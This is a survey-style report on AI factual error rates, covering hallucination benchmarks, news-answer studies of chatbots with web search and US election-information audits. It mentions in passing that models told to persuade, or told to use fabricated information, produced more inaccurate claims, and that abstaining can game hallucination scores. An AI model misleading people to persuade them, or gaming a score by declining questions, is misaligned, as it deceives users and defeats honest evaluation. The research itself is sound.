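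AIGazine later reported error rates from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (a system card is the document in which a developer publishes its test results for a new model). The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 had errors in 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5's error rate per claim is a quarter of the one in the 2025 chart, but its rate of faulty responses is higher. The two rounds of tests must have differed in their prompts or their grading, so their results should not be combined into a trend. Either 0.8% or 5.8% is an accurate error rate for GPT-5.2, depending on whether claims or responses are counted.

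### Difficulty, abstention and grading

Evaluators prefer questions that current models fail, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, presents the test's difficulty as an advantage. GPT-4o and Claude both got fewer than half the questions right. Haas and colleagues filtered the questions again. When several questions relied on the same source page, they kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, if there was one. In their last step, they dropped 73 questions that leading models all got right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6 even though the model had not changed.

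Permission to abstain also has a large effect. Models tested on AA-Omniscience are told that admitting ignorance "is better" than giving a wrong answer. The 2025 paper's net score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts the percentage of questions answered wrongly from the percentage answered correctly, so refusals count as zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this score, which is that a model that refused every question would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. In practice, even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

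Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate is even easier to lower by refusing to answer. On its *AA-Omniscience* ranking from 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines almost every question, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the better rates in 2025, at 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Together, these figures imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrong, more than it got right.

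In most of these tests, another language model grades the answers, and whether a name counts as wrong can depend on the grader's instructions. Haas and colleagues ran SimpleQA's original grader ten times on the same answers and examined those whose grades varied most. One answer concerned who governed the Indian state of Assam from February to May 1949. The model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950, a year later than the question implied. The revised instructions tell the grader to consider only the direct answer, so this reply counts as correct. They also allow small margins on numbers, so an answer that gave an Indian chief justice's tenure as one year and 162 days, one day more than the answer key, changed from wrong to right.

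Haas and colleagues also set rules for hedged answers, which definitions of hallucination treat differently. "I think it is Olaf Scholz" counts as an error if the name is wrong, because it commits to a name. "Either Scholz or Merz" counts as not attempted, because it doesn't choose between them. A rate based on Kim and colleagues' definition would leave out both answers and be lower for the same text.

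### Results for models from 2026

The original AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced it with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy. The models answer without web search or other tools. The next table shows scores over about a year. Some of the percentages come from Artificial Analysis and from Jackson and colleagues. The rest are calculated from their formulas and may be off by up to a few points because of rounding.

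| Model | Test date | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | −10 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 5 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026 | 57 | 37 | 20 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Autumn 2026, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Autumn 2026, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 54 | 11 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a net score of 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33, ahead of GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 got the most questions right. GPT-6 Astra later led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but its score is not comparable with those in the last two rows because it was still tested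 on the old questions. GPT-6 Astra got at most 65% of all questions right, so it got at most about 21% wrong.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon reach similar net scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 answers almost everything, and about a quarter of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right but declines to answer about a third of the questions, so only around 7% of its answers are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 comes between the two with a net score of 48. If Gemini 4 Carbon behaves the same way on political questions, it is clearly safer for an officeholder's name that nobody will check.

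The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 5 had changed in the same direction in July 2026. According to The Decoder, its hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's test rose to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while being unsure of it.

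Developers also run their own tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions written by people at the company. Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Opus 4.6 got 41% right. Outsiders cannot check how hard the questions are, so the results are useful mainly for comparing Claude models.

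Some scores for Claude Fable models also carry the label "fallback". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that safeguards make Claude Fable 5 refuse some test questions, and that an evaluator can have an older Claude model answer them instead. On a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback and 56% when the evaluator counted refusals as failures. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with a fallback, so another model may have written some of its answers. Questions about politics would set off these safeguards less often than questions about biology and computer security, so the fallback probably has little effect on answers about officeholders.

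### Why these are not the error rates of ordinary use

Suppose a model gets 30% of hard questions wrong and 1% of easy ones. If one in twenty of a person's questions is hard, the model will be wrong about 2.5% of the time. If half are hard, it will be wrong 15.5% of the time. A test made entirely of hard questions measures only the 30%. Calculating an everyday error rate also requires the error rate on easy questions and the share of people's questions that are hard.

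*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests from Google, includes FACTS Parametric, whose questions reflect topics that many users have shown interest in. Its designers kept only the questions that were challenging for models, so the results measure performance on just the difficult part of what people want to know.

Reports on the tests sometimes treat every response that earned no credit as a false statement. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* noted that the best model in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, had an overall accuracy of 68.8%, and concluded that it "gets facts wrong roughly one-third of the time". The article limits this conclusion to "these tasks", which matters a great deal when the tasks are selected for difficulty. Some models decline many questions, so Claude 4.5 Opus's score of 30.6% on the questions without search does not mean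 that it gave false answers to the other 69.4%.

For questions about politics, the choice of facts is an even bigger limitation. Test designers avoid answers that change, because they would have to keep updating the answer key. SimpleQA's rules, as Bang and colleagues list them, require that an answer stay the same over time and that the question be answerable as of 2023. FACTS Parametric includes a question about an officeholder only if it specifies the date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" A model that names Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor loses no points on either test. The scores reflect failures to recall fixed facts and the guesses models make instead. They show almost nothing about outdated answers, which make up most of the recorded errors about heads of government.

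Error rates on hard questions may still be a better guide than an everyday average for people who often ask about minor offices. Questions about a county treasurer or a deputy mayor are more like SimpleQA's obscure questions than like a question about the capital of France, and about a quarter of SimpleQA's answers are people's names. However, none of these tests measures the error rate for minor offices.

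### Errors in persuasive political text

People also ask models to write speeches, campaign leaflets and arguments, which have no single right answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open whether models that do better on short answers also do better on long ones. The largest body of evidence on political text comes from an experiment on persuasion.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. In most cases, a participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. Across more than 91,000 conversations,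 the models made 466,769 checkable statements, 19% of which were inaccurate by the study's measure.

GPT-4o extracted the statements from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Statements scoring 50 or less counted as inaccurate. The average score was 77. To validate the scores, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 messages. The correlation between their ratings and the model's was 0.84, where 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

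That is good agreement, but a correlation shows only that people and software ranked the messages similarly. A grader that gave every message ten points too few would have the same correlation and would find many more inaccuracies. All 198 messages also came from one version of GPT-4o. The 19% is therefore less certain than the comparisons between conditions, where a constant bias in the grader would largely cancel out.

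Several methods of making a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. The most persuasive of eight prompts instructed the model to present many facts and evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues used it with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of statements were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. Although the prompt included a request for high-quality facts, the models produced far more statements than usual, and a larger share of them were wrong. GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 statements per conversation to more than 25.

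Training had mixed effects, as the next table shows. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models, with a second model choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models, fine-tuned on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

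The newer GPT-4o differed from the older version in its general post-training, and OpenAI did not present it as a persuasion tool. Larger models were not always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's statements were inaccurate, a rate about 13 percentage points higher than that of the much older GPT-3.5.

The evidence suggests that the models persuaded people by giving them a large volume of information, rather than by lying, and made more errors as they produced more. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate statements rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, more inaccurate statements were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of statements.

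Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These contained an average of 22.1 checkable statements, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or between six and seven inaccurate statements per conversation. For comparison, they give averages of 5.6 statements and 16.0%, or slightly less than one inaccurate statement per conversation. (The 16.0% is lower than the 19% for all statements, so the study evidently calculated the two averages differently.) The 500 conversations therefore had roughly twice the error rate per statement but about seven times as many errors per conversation.

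These results don't give the error rate of an ordinary political answer. The researchers instructed the models to take a side, many of the models were small even for 2025, and all of them are now old. The study also provides little evidence about how often models get names wrong. The researchers chose issues from a polling company's list and used GPT-4o to remove topics that referred directly to individual people. The conversations could still mention politicians, but most were about policies such as taxation or housing, and an inaccurate statement could be either a wrong statistic or a wrong minister.

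### Tests of names, offices and biographies

None of these benchmarks or experiments reports a separate error rate for politicians' names or offices in current models. SimpleQA Verified includes some questions about past officeholders, but its published scores cover all subjects together. Artificial Analysis divides its results into six broad fields, and politics is not one of them. Elbadry and colleagues tested models on heads of government, but their tests don't provide such a rate for current models either.

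A biographical test by Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist in Stockholm, is closer in form. He asked 29 models about his own life and checked the answers against his own knowledge. Several made no errors, including the GPT-5 family, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of these models make many mistakes on SimpleQA Verified, where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 69% of the questions incorrectly. Error rates therefore depend strongly on the choice of questions, and a test about one academic cannot supply a rate for politicians. He has held no elected office, so the models had no predecessor or electoral opponent to confuse him with.

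## Assistants with web search: how wrong names get in and how often news answers fail

The tests in the previous section switched web search off, but many people who ask a chatbot about the news use one that can search. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that about 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* use AI chatbots for news. A search can find the name of a minister who took office yesterday, but it can also return the wrong page, and the model can make mistakes in using a page that is correct.

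Two large studies measured how often assistants with search get the news wrong. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's news. In the EBU–BBC study, journalists rated written answers to more general questions. Both studies also recorded individual failures, which show where wrong names can enter an answer.

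### From question to citation

Suppose that someone asks an assistant who the Belgian justice minister is. Annelies Verlinden succeeded Paul Van Tigchelt in February 2025.

An assistant with web search doesn't always use it. In some products the user turns search on, and in others the model's own output triggers it. The developer's standing instructions also affect whether it searches. Suzgun and colleagues compared the two sets that companies had published. Grok's included the claim that it had "no strict knowledge cutoff", while Claude was instructed to answer from what it knew, warn that this might be out of date, and point the user to web search. Without a search, the name can come only from training, and GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, when Van Tigchelt was still minister.

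A question about who holds an office can look too simple to need a source. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini whether Türkiye was in the EU, its answer gave no link and described membership status as "a fundamental fact that is widely known", according to the EBU study. Omitting a source does little harm in this case because Türkiye has been a candidate for decades. Answering "Who is the Pope?" the same way in May 2025 would have produced the name of Francis, who had died in April.

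If the assistant does search, the model writes a query and a search engine returns a list of pages, some of them old. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot what NATO does, it cited a video from 2022 and an article from 2014, both published before Mark Rutte became secretary general. Other pages are missing because publishers block AI companies' software. Many broadcasters in the EBU study normally block it but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants may have had worse pages to draw on when answering ordinary users.

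The model then has to choose among the results, which may disagree or concern something else. A search for the Belgian justice minister could return a page about the justice minister of Flanders, a separate office in the same country. Suzgun and colleagues found this kind of confusion especially often in Russian, where chatbots answered from a different article about the same person or subject. In another case, GPT-5 relied on reports that Morocco had evacuated 50,000 people from the flooded city of Ksar el-Kebir, while BBC Arabic put the number at about 180,000. The lower figure probably came from earlier in the flood. Pages about a government go out of date in the same way during a reshuffle.

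An assistant can find accurate pages and still give a wrong answer, because the model combines them with what it learned in training. Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often merged articles from different dates into one account. The model can also contradict the page it cites. In a May 2025 response to Radio France, Gemini said Donald Trump might be re-elected, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. The model can also confuse who said or did what, as when ChatGPT attributed a statement by Zelensky's minister to Zelensky himself.

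Finally, the assistant attaches citations. These may support the name, have nothing to do with it, or lead to a page that does not exist. Yle's reviewers used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that only give the appearance of research. An assistant that cites pages more often is not necessarily more accurate. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 cited at least one page in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth of six in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often (85%) and ranked third.

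### Same-day news questions in February 2026

From 9 to 22 February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected each day's top articles from six BBC News services. These publish in English for the US and Canada, in French for Africa, and in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 questions per service per day from the articles, 2,100 in total. Each question was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a place, a quotation or a name, and had five answer options. The wrong options were plausible, and some attached a fact to the wrong person.

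Six chatbots answered every question with their own web search switched on, which produced 12,600 answers. The questions stated the day's date, and every model's training data ended long before February 2026. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
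| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

These are good results for news that was only hours old. In 2022, the best systems with search scored about 60% on RealTimeQA, a similar test. Small differences in the table mean little because each model's score in each language covers only 350 questions. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions.

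Every model did worst in Hindi. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two members of the research team, gives an error rate of about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages, excluding GPT-4o mini, the oldest and weakest model. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English pages, and English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant mariners were Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10%, a figure that circulates in English-language sources.

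Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots found harder in every language. The researchers also sent all questions from servers in the United States, which may have returned more English pages than a user in India would get. Errors about officeholders probably concentrate on officials whom only the local press covers, because an English page about the office may be older or may not exist.

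### What caused the errors

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. All three agreed on 54.5% of them, and at least two agreed on 90.6%.

| Cause | What happened | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | The search found little or nothing relevant | 38.8% |
| Source divergence | The search found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| Answer formatting | The chatbot had the right information but gave the wrong option or an unreadable answer | 9.2% |
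| Inference override | The chatbot replaced what the page stated with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Entity misbinding | The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
| Reading comprehension | The chatbot misread a correct page | 3.3% |
| Temporal misalignment | The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| Qualifier binding | The chatbot dropped a word such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

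The first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that better search would help more than better reasoning, because models that found the right page nearly always took the right answer from it. They add that the search system's effect is hard to separate from the model's, because the model writes the query and picks the pages. Outsiders also can't inspect the companies' search systems, so the shares are approximate.

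Entity misbinding accounts for 67 of the 12,600 answers in the table, or 0.5%, and temporal misalignment for 27, or 0.2%. These figures can leave out wrong names because each error has only one label. If a chatbot finds a page about the wrong minister and copies the name correctly, the error belongs under source divergence. Suzgun and colleagues think the table undercounts date errors for the same reason. The 12,600 answers also include many to questions about numbers or places, where no wrong name was possible.

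Some of the errors would not have misled anyone who read the chatbot's explanation. When asked which part of the Indian government houses the country's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 selected the Ministry of External Affairs, but its explanation gave the correct answer, the Cabinet Secretariat. In other cases the chatbot was arguably right. The BBC wrote that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from season figures on Wikipedia and chose five million, which was counted as wrong.

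### Without search and without options

When search was switched off, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4, with the other models in between. Grok 4 went from less than one error a day to about twelve, out of 25 questions. The models still got 51–61% right without search, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the news concerns people and disputes that the models already knew from training, so they could often rule out some options.

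Multiple choice also makes the task easier because the right answer is always among the options. Suzgun and colleagues tested this on 6 April 2026 by asking one day's questions with and without options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. The drop ranged from about 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

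About 29% of the free answers earned no credit, but fewer may have been false, because the graders also marked replies such as "I could not find..." as incorrect. The study does not count those replies separately.

### Questions with a mistake in them

People often ask about the news with a wrong assumption, called a false premise, built into the question. To test the effect of false premises, Suzgun and colleagues took English questions from four days and changed one fact in each question. One altered question asked what share of a policy programme the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation", when the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A sixth answer option let the chatbot reject the question, for example as having too little information to answer.

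Four models each answered 100 of these questions. On ordinary questions from the same days, they had scored 88–96%.

| Model | Flagged the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did little better than random guessing, which would score about 17%. One question asked for Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name and included the false premise that he had died at 84. The person who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 replied "Jesse Louis Jackson Jr." without mentioning that the son was alive, and cited a biographical page about him. Because the reply and the page both matched the son, the citation would have made the false premise look confirmed.

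The same could happen with a former officeholder. If someone asks in 2026 what Chancellor Scholz said about this week's budget, a search may find a speech by Merz, and an assistant that keeps the user's premise could attribute Merz's words to Scholz. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that models accept the user's version of events and look for information that fits it, though they did not observe the models' searches directly.

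The scores probably exaggerate the problem, however. In the Jackson example, the options also included the father's real birth name, Jesse Louis Burns, but the marking scheme accepted only "None of the above". A chatbot that spotted the mix-up and gave the father's name would have helped the user but been marked wrong. This may partly explain why Claude flagged 78% of the false premises but got only 46% of the questions right. The flagging rate better indicates whether a user would learn of the mistake. By that measure, GPT-5 still did badly, and even Gemini 3 Pro missed one false premise in five.

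The researchers deliberately made these errors subtle, and they describe the results as suggestive. The test does not measure how often people's questions contain such errors.

### Written answers in the EBU–BBC study

The EBU and the BBC studied answers closer to those users see. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 "core" questions. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?", "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added others. The broadcasters used the free versions of the assistants and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

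In total, 271 journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context, without knowing which assistant had written them. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

Of the 2,709 core answers rated, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least a minor one. The most common significant issue was poor sourcing (31%), followed by inaccuracy, including inaccurate quotations (20%), and missing context (14%).

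The next table gives the figures for each assistant. The last two columns are calculated from the counts in the study's appendix. "Facts" leaves out the separate rating for quotations, and the last column covers only answers that contained a direct quotation.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
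| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with a significant factual error. Its main fault was that it gave no direct links in 42% of its answers, or credited a broadcaster without linking to it. The test may have encouraged this, because each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. The EBU study suggests that Gemini may have responded by adding phrases such as "according to" without finding a matching page.

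The 45% is therefore not a share of false answers. DW, one of the participants, reported that the assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", but an accurate answer with no link also counts towards that figure. On facts alone, the appendix shows that journalists rated 50% of the answers completely accurate, 31% as having minor inaccuracies and 17% as having significant ones. (The other 2% or so were "don't know".)

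The share of answers with a significant accuracy problem also varied between broadcasters, from 8% to 40%. The study was not designed to compare languages, and each broadcaster rated only about 120 core answers, so some of the variation may come from chance or stricter reviewers.

The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 core and additional questions, or 0.5%. The EBU study compares this with research by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later as they adopted live search. A search nearly always returns something, and an assistant can write an answer from the results even when they don't contain the name the user wanted.

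### Two rounds of BBC tests

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU study could compare the BBC's results from the two rounds. The first round covered 362 answers and the second 237.

| Significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the improvement in accuracy is less certain. The difference is six points, with a standard error of nearly four if the answers are treated as independent samples. Much of that difference comes from Gemini, which went from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

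The two rounds also differed in ways that could have affected the results. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which would tend to hide progress. On the other hand, the organizers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer stories that were still changing, which are harder for assistants.

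The companies have since replaced the models tested in both rounds. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5 by October 2025. The 45% figure describes the older products, but Advanced Television was still repeating it in July 2026.

### Why the two studies give different figures

The chatbots in the 2026 study got 12% of questions wrong, while the EBU–BBC study found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers and significant issues of any kind in 45%. Newer models explain only part of this difference.

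The 2026 questions each had one short answer, which the chatbot could pick from five options. A question like "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" needs several paragraphs, with many names, dates and figures that could be wrong. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 2% chance of being seriously wrong, about 18% of such answers will contain at least one serious error. A chatbot could therefore do very well on single facts and still match the EBU's accuracy figure.

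The studies also define an error differently. Suzgun and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it did not match the option taken from the BBC article, even if the difference was trivial. The journalists in the second study could overlook a trivial difference, but they could also penalize a correct answer for missing context or a bad link. The first study is more useful for judging whether a chatbot can find one fact in today's news, and the second for judging what a reader can take from a whole answer.

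Neither gives a rate of wrong officeholders. In the EBU–BBC study, a significant inaccuracy could be a wrong death toll, a misdescribed law or a former minister named as the current one. One question, "Who is the Pope?", was directly about an officeholder. With four assistants and 23 sets of tests (Yle ran one in Finnish and one in Swedish), it could have produced up to 92 answers. The study describes three that named Francis but does not state how many there were in total.

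Newer audits have mostly tested how chatbots handle false claims. NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some repeated misinformation that Full Fact had already corrected in published articles.

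## How often election answers are wrong

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots on questions voters ask, such as how to register, which district they live in and who is on the ballot. The share of answers with errors ranged from 0% to about 36%. Some chatbots did much better than others, but much of the range comes from differences in what each group asked and what it counted as an error. Several tests covered only voting rules, so they are weak evidence of how often chatbots give wrong names.

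Fairly few voters have relied on these answers so far. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US voters had used a chatbot to look up election information. Other surveys put the share at 10–15% of Americans, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that such voters treat chatbots as nonpartisan researchers and an alternative to news coverage and voter guides. They probably need help most with minor local contests, where chatbots have the least information to draw on.

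### Why local elections are a hard case

"Who is running for sheriff in Washington County?" has many answers because about thirty states have a county of that name, while "Who is running for president?" has one answer for the whole country. Thousands of counties, cities and school districts elect people to offices with the same titles, and web pages describe those contests in nearly the same words, often with only the place name to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues found that a common association crowds out a rare one under these conditions, so a model asked about an obscure Washington County could name the sheriff of a well-covered one.

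Many contests also depend on the voter's exact address. One home can lie in separate districts for Congress, each chamber of the state legislature, the county commission and the school board. To find a district, software has to convert the address to a point on a map and check which boundary contains it. A language model can't do this reliably from text alone, so it needs a lookup tool or a page that already has the answer. District boundaries also change. Texas and California both redrew their congressional districts for 2026, so a page from the 2024 election now gives many of their residents the wrong district.

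Candidate lists change until shortly before the vote, as people file, withdraw or lose a primary. *Voter's Helper*, an article about the election site that the search company Perplexity launched in 2024, reports that the site made errors about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s withdrawal from the presidential race, in candidate profiles and in how it handled write-in candidates. Kennedy's withdrawal was national news, but when someone drops out of a school board race, the only notice may be a revised list on a county website.

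Many local races get hardly any reliable coverage. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) calls topics with little authoritative information "data voids" and warns that hostile actors can exploit them. Someone with no hostile intent can also fill a void by using AI to generate a page for every county in a state.

### Congressional districts in the *Washington Post* test

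Schaul and Duncan collected more than 3,000 voter guides for their county-by-county *Washington Post* test. Wilkins reports that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. So out of every 100 guides, about 48 gave no district, 41 gave the right one and 11 gave a wrong one.

The subheading of Wilkins's article, "A nearly 48-percent error rate", treats the missing districts as the errors. A missing district is less harmful than a wrong one, especially if the guide tells the voter where to look it up. For someone whose guide names a district, the relevant figure is 22%. That figure would miss a guide that has the right district but names the wrong House candidates.

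The sample represents counties rather than voters, with about one guide for each of the little over 3,100 counties in the United States. Loving County, Texas, with fewer than a hundred residents, therefore counted about as much as Los Angeles County, with nearly ten million. Most small counties lie within a single congressional district, so a chatbot can get the right answer from the county's name alone. Large counties are often split between several districts, so the address matters more, but they also get more coverage. The share of voters who would receive a wrong district could be higher or lower than the share of guides that gave one.

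### AI-generated sites as sources

Wilkins also writes that false information in the guides "usually traced back" to other AI-generated websites. This account is second-hand and careless. For instance, it describes the Wyoming candidates as running in municipal elections, when they were seeking statewide office. "Usually" may be too strong, but the *Post* did document the problem, most clearly in the Georgia site that assigned all of Burke County to the wrong district.

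An AI-generated site can have a large effect because it offers a page that matches the question exactly. When someone asks who is on the ballot in a small county, the county's own list may be a scanned document that search software reads poorly, and the local newspaper may have closed. An AI-generated page with the county's name in its title can then be the best match available. An assistant that cites it may be repeating another language model's guess.

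Tests of answers about voting rules show far fewer such errors. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, 60% of the links in answers to ordinary questions led to government sites and about 25% to civic nonprofits. They found no sign that anyone had successfully manipulated the sources. Every state publishes its registration deadline and identification rules, so an assistant has an official page to find. It may not find one that lists every candidate on the ballot for a particular address.

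Official sources don't guarantee a right answer either. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the two most accurate models in that study, yet government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. Gemini also cited about three times as many pages. Answers without citations were far worse, with only a third accurate and complete. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect the model had not searched in those cases.

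### Voting rules in ten states

De la Fuente and colleagues ran their test in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five that assumed fraud or some other disputed claim. They put every question to six models in both English and Spanish, producing 2,400 answers. A language model first flagged possible errors in the answers to the ordinary questions. Seven analysts then coded each of these answers against a reference that the team had checked against official sources.

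Of the 900 ordinary answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. The next table shows each model's result in English and how much lower it was in Spanish.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Percentage points lost in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
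| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |

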